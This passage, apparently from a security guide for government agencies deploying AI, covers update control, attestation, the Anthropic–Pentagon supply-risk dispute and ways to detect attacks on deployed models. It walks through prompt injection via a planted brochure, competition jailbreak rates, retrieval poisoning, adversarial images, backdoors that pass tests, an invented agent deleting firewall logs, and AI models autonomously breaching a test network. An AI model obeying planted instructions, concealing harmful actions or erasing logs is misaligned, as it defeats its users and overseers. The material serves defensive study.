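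Neither a corrupt employee at the supplier nor one at the agency can then insert a change alone. The loading software should also reject versions older than the current one unless someone approves the rollback. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall an old release that has valid signatures but a known flaw. The agency also needs a faster route for urgent security repairs, and that route needs guarding because an attacker would naturally describe a malicious update as urgent.

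Requiring two approvals lets the agency block an update, but doesn't let it make the update it wants. If it rejects version 5, it still has version 4, which becomes more outdated every month.

### Proving what is running on someone else's machine

A digest is hard to rely on when another company's computer calculates it, because the operator could simply report the expected value. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this problem. It uses a chip containing a private key that its maker built in and that the operator cannot easily extract. It works as follows:

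1. As the machine starts, it records a digest of each piece of software before running it, and then of the model's files.
2. The agency's computer sends it a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the digests together with that number.
4. The agency's computer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the digests with those of the approved version.
5. The agency sends its data only if everything matches.

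The random number stops an operator from replaying an old report that was accurate when it was recorded. Attestation could in principle let outsiders check even a company's own service, if the company agreed and published the digests of what it runs.

Attestation requires trust in the chip's maker and in the physical security of the building. In 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation report. Like a valid signature, attestation cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the approved version.

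A company can also use attestation to protect its weights from theft, by encrypting them and releasing the decryption key only to machines that pass the check. This may persuade a reluctant company to let the weights leave its premises. But if the machine needs to get the key from the company at every restart, the company can stop the model by withholding it. An agency that accepts encrypted weights should run the key server itself and make sure that no licence expires during an operation.

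### Checking an update

The agency should repeat a fixed set of secret tests each time the model changes. If the company runs the model as its own service, the agency should also repeat the tests on a schedule, since the company may change something without saying so.

Suppose the old version answers 90% of 2,000 items correctly and the new one 88%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

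√(0.90 × 0.10/2,000 + 0.88 × 0.12/2,000) ≈ 0.0099

or about one percentage point. The fall of two points is thus about two standard errors. If the model had not really changed, chance would produce a fall this large about 2% of the time. That is good enough to hold back an update while somebody looks into it. An agency that ran the test every week would get about one false alarm a year.

The test is worse at catching real changes. If the model's true ability fell by two points, a test with 2,000 items would show a fall of at least two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting a one-point fall that often would take about 7,500 items, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 15,000.

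Pairing the answers takes much less work than writing thousands of new items. The agency gives both versions the same 2,000 items and compares only the items that exactly one version got right. If the new version fails 70 items that the old one got right, and gets right 30 that the old one failed, the overall fall is 40 items, or two percentage points. If the update made no difference, those 100 items should split roughly evenly, and the standard error of the gap between the two groups is √100, or 10 items. A gap of 40 is therefore four standard errors, which chance almost never produces. With 60 items worse and 40 better, the fall is only one percentage point, but it is still two standard errors.

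This works because most answers stay the same from one version to the next. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, about 390 items would differ and the advantage would disappear. Many models' answers are partly random, so the agency should first run the old version twice to see how many answers change by chance. It also has to save the old version's answer to every item, since a supplier may retire that version.

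An average score can hide a large change in a small group of items. If all 40 extra errors fell on the 100 items that mention one contractor, the score on those items would drop from 90% to 50%, while the overall score would drop by the same two points as before. The agency should break down the results by client, language and type of task. With many groups, a few will score badly by chance, so the agency should retest a suspicious group with new items before accusing anyone.

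### The American rule against remote switches

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, sets policy for AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Section 2(c) requires them to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This duty falls on the agencies, so a company is bound only once an agency puts the rule into its contract.

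The section covers what a company could do, even if it never does it. Agencies may use "contractual clauses or other means" to meet it, but a company forbidden by contract from switching off its own servers could still do so. Read strictly, the rule would keep mission systems off companies' own services and push them towards isolated networks, or government clouds where the agency controls access.

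The wording also leaves unclear whether approval applies to everything on the list or only to modifications. If it applies only to modifications, no company could ever hold an emergency switch. The White House took the broader reading in its summary, which describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system without prior approval. Under that reading, a supplier could keep a switch if the government agreed.

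Section 3(b) requires agencies, where the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with section 2, including contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies may end a contract for default, which means the supplier failed to do what it promised, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations or testing, but must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

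It is less clear whether a supplier breaks the policy by banning certain uses in its terms of service. Nguyen and Horowitz discuss the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum gives the government control of a deployed system but leaves open who decides what the system may lawfully do. Both issues came up in a dispute that had begun months earlier.

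### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

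Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military decisions. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws.

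#### The fear of altered updates

The government's technical case came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, or might contain hidden biases and backdoors. Michael described an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the later appeal ruling, quotes him as saying the incident raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

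Anthropic answered in sworn evidence that once it has delivered a Claude Gov model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. The weights do not change on their own. Updating the model means training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The ban on the two uses is only a contract term, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. The company called the incident a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

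The government submitted nothing to contradict the evidence about access, and the court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had retreated from the claim of a back door. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can read.

#### Two courts and two laws

The case split because challenges under each law go to a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary order in Anthropic's favour on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 27 August she ruled for the company on all its main claims except the claim that the president had exceeded his powers. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a fair hearing. She found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in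 the first law, section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. She stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the judges weighed a contained financial loss to one company against interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

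In the final ruling, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049). This second law, section 4713, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can do this without any bad motive. He pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users.

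According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour anew in each version and that the department cannot go on using AI "trapped in amber", so its argument did not depend on a remote switch. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously the prospect that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail.

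Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers deliberate, deceptive attacks. A supplier that openly states and enforces its terms does not fit that description. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

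The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, takes up her argument in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors.

Differences between the two laws explain much of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute the San Francisco court's reading of section 3252. But the wording of the laws does not explain why the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

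On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors.

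### Control and permitted use

An engineer can determine whether a supplier can access a running system by examining the network, the keys and the update process. According to the evidence in the San Francisco case, Anthropic cannot access a running Claude Gov system. Digests and attestation reports cannot settle whether the Pentagon may use a model in autonomous weapons, which depends on law, contract and policy.

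A company can build its rules about use into a model's weights during training. Such restrictions work even on an isolated network, without any action by the company. The D.C. Circuit's concern about future versions is therefore reasonable even if there is no remote switch. The same concern applies to other suppliers of closed models, since they also decide how to train the next release. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges raised the unpredictability of such models at the hearing in May, but any model that might replace Claude would be unpredictable too.

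An agency can test for open refusals fairly easily by including its lawful tasks, even unpleasant ones, in the acceptance test and counting how many the model declines. One refusal that the government cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the CDC's work. Testing before deployment would probably have revealed the problem.

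Secret changes are much harder to find. Lin noted that the government never explained why the department's own tests would miss hidden biases. Research on backdoors shows how they could, since a model can pass thousands of tests and still respond to a rare trigger. This supports the department's general worry about models it cannot inspect, but it is not evidence that Anthropic would plant a backdoor.

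The remaining disagreement is about how much uncertainty a military customer should have to accept. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had also filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. His point holds even for a supplier that has no access to the running model, because a commander may not know whether the company will sue, refuse to help or withhold the next version. A clear contract reduces that uncertainty whichever side's terms it adopts. The worst arrangement for planning is one that requires a decision during an operation. Michael said Anthropic proposed this at a December 2025 meeting, when it offered to consider exceptions if the department called in real time. Lin found no evidence that the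 company had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

### A second supplier

An agency that can move its work to another model is less exposed to every problem described so far, including a dispute over terms. NSPM-11 tells defence and intelligence agencies to bring in advanced models from several suppliers.

An agency can lose a model quickly, as happened in early 2026 when the US government withdrew Anthropic's models from its own agencies. On 27 February the General Services Administration suspended all of them on its shared AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The Defense Department, where contractors had built Claude into other products, gave its offices 180 days to remove it.

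An agency that contracts with a second company for a backup model also has to run that model regularly on real tasks, because prompts and tools adjusted to one model often work badly with another. It should store its documents, tests and records in formats that both models can use. It should also practise switching models, and measure how long the switch takes and how much accuracy drops. This work costs money every year, and the agency may never need the backup.

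Two suppliers may also share a weakness. Both models might run in the same company's cloud, so one failure would stop both, or they might have been trained on the same poisoned web text. Two products built on the same public model could share a backdoor. If the agency wants the second model to check the first one's answers, it should choose one with a different maker, base model and host.

### National models and national hosting

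The problem is worse for other governments, because most leading suppliers are American or Chinese. France has chosen a national supplier, the Paris company Mistral AI. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives the forces access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Canada signed an agreement in 2025 with the Toronto company Cohere to explore the use of AI in government.

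Switzerland's public universities went further and trained a model themselves. Apertus, released in September 2025, comes with its weights, its training recipe and documentation of its training data, so outsiders can examine things that commercial suppliers keep secret. Its larger version has 70 billion weights, far fewer than leading models, and is correspondingly less able. It could suit translating or sorting documents, where knowing the model's origin matters more than solving the hardest problems.

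Britain and Australia have focused on where the machines are and who can access them. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google in 2025 for a cloud isolated from the public internet. Australia is paying Amazon at least A$2 billion over a decade to build a cloud for its most secret data.

Local hosting makes it harder for a foreign company to cut off a service, but the company remains subject to its own country's laws. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. A national model avoids that problem only if its host is also not subject to foreign orders. Even then it will probably run on American-designed chips, so the government still depends on another country for replacement hardware and for the keys that any attestation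 relies on.

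## Detecting attacks on a system in use

Attackers can still target a model after it has passed its tests and its updates are controlled. Most large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches their computers for signs of attack. Its staff know how to spot malware and stolen passwords, but many attacks on AI systems arrive as ordinary-looking pictures, documents or questions, which rarely trigger older alarms.

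### What the watch team needs to record

Suppose the team learns in March that someone planted a misleading document in January. The team can find the answers it affected only if the system was already recording which documents each task used.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including attached files and the operator's instructions | Altered pictures and hidden instructions |
| Retrieved documents, with their digests and sources | Which document led to a bad answer |
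| Tool calls, with their full contents, including refused ones | An agent doing something its task didn't require |
| Outputs | Leaked secrets, and answers that changed without good reason |
| Model version, with digests of the weights, system prompt and settings | Whether new behaviour began with an update |
| Account activity, including changes to permissions | Stolen accounts and mass querying |

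Each record also needs a task number, so an investigator can follow one request from the question to the final action. If an agent starts other agents, their records should carry the same number.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, also tells operators to record an agent's reasoning, but warns that the logs are long, repetitive and hard to interpret. They are fairly cheap to store. If an assistant handles 10,000 tasks a day and reads two megabytes of text for each, a full record is about seven terabytes a year, which fits on one large disk. No team could read that much, so software has to pick out the few tasks that a person should review.

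An agent should not be able to change its own log. The guidance describes an invented case in which an agent that installs security updates has permission to write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The guidance recommends keeping logs where agents cannot write to them and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log. The logs also need protection from spies, because they contain every question the agency's analysts have asked.

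A team can check for gaps in its records and alarms using MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The catalogue groups techniques by the attacker's goal, and the team can check which of its records would show each technique. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, ATLAS and similar lists concentrate on weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks that only work on agents.

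### Inputs altered to fool a classifier

An attacker can make a classifier misread a picture by changing it slightly. Given a picture *x* whose correct label is *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that gives the largest value of

loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), with size(*δ*) ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the classifier, and the limit *ε* keeps the change too small for a person to notice. The search proceeds in small steps, as in trigger inversion, but the change only has to work on one picture. To fool a camera, the attacker can instead put a conspicuous pattern on the object itself, as with the doctored stop sign.

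The main trace of an attack is the altered picture, so the system has to keep each file as it was submitted, not just a shrunken copy. If the attacker experimented on the agency's own system, the log will also contain a long run of nearly identical pictures. Keeping a model's weights secret makes detection slightly easier, because outsiders can't practise on their own copy.

One way to detect altered pictures is to compress or crop each picture slightly and classify it again. An attacker's calculated changes often stop working after this, so if the label changes, the picture may have been altered. A disagreement with another kind of sensor is stronger evidence, since paint that fools a camera usually doesn't affect radar. Tests of these checks mostly use known attacks, so the published detection rates are probably higher than the rates against an attacker who has studied the check.

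False alarms limit how widely a team can use these checks. Suppose 10 of 100,000 pictures a day are altered, and a check detects 90% of altered pictures but also flags 2% of unaltered ones. It would raise about 2,000 alarms a day, of which nine would be correct. If the team checked only the 500 pictures that somebody was about to act on, it would get about ten false alarms a day, which a person could review.

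Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that a picture's label will not change, but only for small alterations to the picture. The system adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies them all and takes the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that label, no change smaller than *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.25 and 99% agreement, the limit is about 0.58. Turning one black pixel white is a change of about 1.7, because a pixel has three colour values, so even a small sticker is far outside the guarantee.

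### Prompt injection, followed through an assistant

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to tell them apart. The clearest sign of an attack is a tool call that doesn't serve the user's request.

Suppose an agency collects public documents about a foreign port, and someone has planted a brochure among them. The brochure contains an instruction for any AI system that reads it to email the canteen's lunch menu to an outside address. An analyst then asks the agency's AI assistant to summarise the documents.

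| Time | Event | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The analyst asks for a summary | Account, request, model version, and permission to read this folder and write one draft |
| 09:01 | The assistant opens the brochure | The brochure's digest and the website it came from |
| 09:01 | A filter scans the brochure and lets it through | A suspicion score just under the threshold |
| 09:02 | The model tries to send the menu | The complete email call, with address and text |
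| 09:02 | The permission checker refuses | The reason, which is that this task may not send email |
| 09:03 | An alarm reaches the watch team | A link to everything the assistant had read |

The permission checker is an ordinary program outside the model. It only compares the call with a list of permissions fixed before the assistant opened any documents. It never processes the brochure, so the text there cannot change which calls it allows. The team can then search the log for other tasks that opened a file with the same digest, before containing the damage and preserving evidence.

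If the brochure had contained an instruction to leave a certain shipping company out of the summary, blocking forbidden tool calls would not have stopped the assistant from following it. A person or a second model would have to compare the summary with the documents to detect the omission. The second model would read the same brochure and could also follow the instruction, so it should have no tools, and nobody should treat its approval as proof.

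### How well injection defences do in tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts against 13 models from American and Chinese companies. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use office or shopping tools, write code, or operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a program.

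To succeed, an attack usually had to do harm and hide it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked whether the final answer revealed it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got the agent to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would have seen an ordinary list of emails. A team that keeps only final answers would miss this kind of attack, but a record of tool calls would at least show that the agent had marked the message as read.

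Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once, and that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse was rare. An agency can therefore test its own model with attacks that have beaten more resistant ones.

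The participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack. But each had only one exchange with the agent, and a real attacker might have several. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks in a single exchange, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

These were models from 2025, and their successors seem to be improving slowly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model roughly matched or beat Claude Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

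Developers also sell and publish separate defences, such as filters that scan documents for injected instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against injections and jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automatic searches and human testers, and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. In one comparison, the human testers succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none.

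The 90% counts attacks that the researchers had improved over many tries, so it isn't comparable with the competition's success rate per attempt. But it shows that a defence's score against old attacks barely predicts how it will do against a determined opponent. An agency choosing a filter should ask who attacked it, how many tries they had, and whether they knew how it worked.

### Why repetition matters

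An attacker can send a hundred emails as easily as one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 8.5% | 59% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A model that resists 99% of attacks will probably fail at least once against someone who tries 100 times. Real attempts are not fully independent, since the same text sent repeatedly to the same model tends to fail for the same reason. But in the competition, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

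Repeated attempts also give the watch team more chances to notice an attack. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 50% chance of raising an alarm, and that the team shuts the attacker out at the first alarm. The attacker's chance of succeeding before then is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.50), or about 2%, even with unlimited attempts. If only one attempt in ten raised an alarm, the chance would still be only about 9%. A mediocre detector can therefore be very useful, provided that someone responds to its alarms.

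Alarms often go unanswered because there are so many. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alarms in security centres rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. Staff would therefore have to look into about 17 alarms to find one real problem. Refused tool calls are worth checking first, since an assistant that only summarises documents has little reason to try to send email.

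### Limiting what an agent can reach

There are far fewer actions an agent can take than ways of asking for them, so a permission limit has less to recognise than a filter, which has to catch an injection in any wording or language. For example, an agent with no email tool cannot send an email, whatever it reads and however often the attacker tries.

An injection can make an agent leak secrets to an outsider only if the agent reads text the outsider can influence, has access to the secrets, and can send data out. An agency can therefore prevent such leaks by removing any one of these conditions. For example, one agent might read collected documents on a machine with no outside connection, while another handles correspondence and never sees the documents.

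The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and only the permissions its task requires. Permissions should expire when the task ends, and the system should check them at every call, because an agent that is checked only when it starts may keep using a permission after the agency has withdrawn it. A person should approve actions that could cause damage or would be hard to undo, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers have to decide which actions need approval, because an injection could cause the agent to skip approval if the agent made that decision.

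One of the guidance's invented scenarios shows what can happen without such limits. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. So if permissions are too broad, even complete logs may not reveal an attack.

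Limits do not stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has. In the competition, the harmful actions were always related to the agent's task, and an email assistant must be able to mark an email as read. Some research systems also track where each piece of data came from, so that text from an untrusted document can appear in a summary but cannot determine who receives an email. Such systems have stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard collection of injection tests. But after the failures of the 12 defences, it would be unwise to rely on that result until skilled attackers have had time to try to break these systems.

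Limits also make agents less useful, and approvals take up people's time. If agents send 300 approval requests a day and each takes two minutes to judge, reviewing them takes ten hours. People who have to approve that many routine requests will probably stop reading them carefully, so it is better to require approval only for a few serious actions.

The guidance also says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Much intelligence work is both risky and sensitive, so an agency that gives an agent captured files is going beyond what its own government's security experts advise. That may be reasonable if the agent can only write drafts, but a senior official should make the decision explicitly.

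### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

A retrieval system usually turns each document, or part of one, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question, finds the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model. An attacker who can add documents to the system writes one that closely matches a likely question and contains a false answer.

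Unlike poisoned training data, a false document takes effect as soon as the system indexes it. A large document store gives little protection. If the system retrieves five documents per question, a false one only has to be among the five best matches, whether the store holds a thousand documents or ten million.

A planted document may contain no instructions, only a false statement such as the wrong date for a ship's arrival, so a filter that looks for injected instructions will miss it. The best evidence is in the retrieval log, which records which documents an answer depended on, when they arrived and who added them.

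The watch team can test an answer by removing one retrieved document at a time and asking the question again. If removing a document changes the answer, and no other source supports the original answer, the team should check where that document came from. With five documents, the test takes five extra runs, so it is practical for important answers but not for every question. It also raises false alarms, because removing a true report that contains fresh news changes the answer in the same way. The test therefore finds answers that rest on a single source, which an analyst would want to know anyway, but it doesn't show whether that source is truthful.

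Controlling who can add documents is more dependable. The agency can require a named account for each addition, sign approved documents, and keep material from the open web in a separate store so that answers based on it can be labelled. A chatbot that searches the web uses the web itself as its store, which is why states publish articles aimed at chatbots.

### Copying a model through its answers

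Someone who can use a model can copy some of its abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, does not require access to the original model's weights. Copying an ordinary commercial model mainly harms its supplier. The risk to an agency is greater if it has fine-tuned the model on secret material, because the answers may reveal some of it. An attacker can also test altered inputs on the copy before using them on the original.

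Large-scale copying of a system through its answers is easy to detect. Suppose 1,000 analysts each ask 50 questions a day. Someone who wants a million answers within a month has to ask about 33,000 questions a day, which would raise the system's total traffic by two-thirds. If the questions all came from one account, its traffic would be nearly 700 times the normal amount. The questions would also look unusual, because someone copying the system tends to work through subjects systematically and rarely follows up on an answer.

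Copying a narrow skill is harder to detect. If 5,000 answers are enough to imitate how the model sorts one kind of report, the copier needs no more questions than a hundred analysts ask in a day. Legitimate bulk work, such as translating an archive, can look similar, so the agency can ask staff to register such jobs in advance and investigate unregistered ones. It should also compare activity across accounts. On a closed network, any unexplained bulk querying points to an insider or a stolen account.

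A daily limit on questions slows copying. At 500 per account, collecting a million answers would take one account 2,000 days, while ordinary analysts would rarely notice the limit. Token probabilities make copying more efficient, so suppliers can also withhold them. But BAIT needs them to search for backdoors, so the supplier should still provide them to the agency's testers.

### The machines around the model

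An intruder who controls the server can copy or change the model's weights, add documents to the retrieval store or erase the logs without having to trick the model. Breaking into a well-defended network used to require a skilled team, but a British test from late 2026 suggests that this is changing.

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the two OpenAI models attacked the institute's hardest simulated network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not plant a weakness for the models to find.

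| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed on this network at least 78% of the time.

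Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had automatic security controls but no team watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no passwords. The test therefore shows what the models can do after gaining a foothold rather than whether they can gain one. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. The institute regards the result as a minimum for what the models can do.

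Other evidence is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, far more than the 34 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, but failed to solve the other 140. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the models' progress. When AI models broke into real systems during security tests that summer, they mostly used simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords, so fixing basic faults still matters a great deal.

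OpenAI restricts who can use its models for hacking, but the restrictions may not stop attackers for long. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, models with public weights were four to five months behind the leading ones on 70 smaller hacking tasks. Those tasks cannot show whether the gap is the same for attacks on whole networks, but if it is, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in the first half of 2027.

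KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their risks, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. An agency that holds model weights should also plan for an intruder who is already inside its systems.

The size of the weights helps protect them from theft. Copying a 1,000-gigabyte model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes just over two hours. If the network lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the model, copying takes 100 days, which gives the team time to notice. A retrieval store may need a stricter limit, since its most secret documents could fit in a few megabytes.

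A limit on outgoing data does not prevent tampering. The backdoor in *BADENGRAM* changed about 33 million weights, or roughly 67 megabytes at two bytes each, and a false document can be far smaller. The accounts that run the model should therefore be able to read the weights and the store but not write to them. A separate machine should run the regular digest checks and keep an unalterable copy of the logs.

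The watch team also has to act quickly. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which a CISA team attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time. One organisation's security centre spotted the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The attackers read the security staff's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

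The fastest run on Zero Energy took five hours, so a team that reacts in twenty minutes might well interrupt such an attack. But disconnecting the first few machines did not stop CISA's team, which eventually took control of the whole Windows network at both organisations.

Decoys can provide alarms that are rarely false. The team can leave a fake password in a settings file, or a fake set of weights on a server, and tell nobody else. Since no honest user has a reason to touch either, a single attempt to use one justifies alerting someone immediately, even at night.

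## Telling whether a picture, recording or text was made by AI

A security agency may have to decide within an hour whether a video of a foreign general is real. An analyst can look for traces that AI generation leaves in the file, check for a watermark added by the generator's maker, or read a signed record of where the file came from. Forgers can choose tools that add no watermark or record, so analysts of hostile material mostly have to rely on traces, which are the least dependable of the three.

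### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples of real and synthetic media. It learns statistical differences between them, many too faint for a person to notice. For example, many image generators make a small picture and enlarge it in stages, which leaves patterns among neighbouring pixels that camera images don't have. The free detector NPR looks for these patterns. Another, DistilDIRE, relies on the finding that an image generator can usually reproduce a synthetic picture more closely than a photograph.

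Video detectors mostly check faces, where signs of forgery can include a faint edge around a swapped face or lips that don't quite match the words. Audio detectors analyse the sound wave or how its frequencies change over time. Many text detectors measure perplexity, which is how hard the words are for a language model to predict, because AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. These detectors are therefore also prone to flagging plain or formulaic human writing as AI-made.

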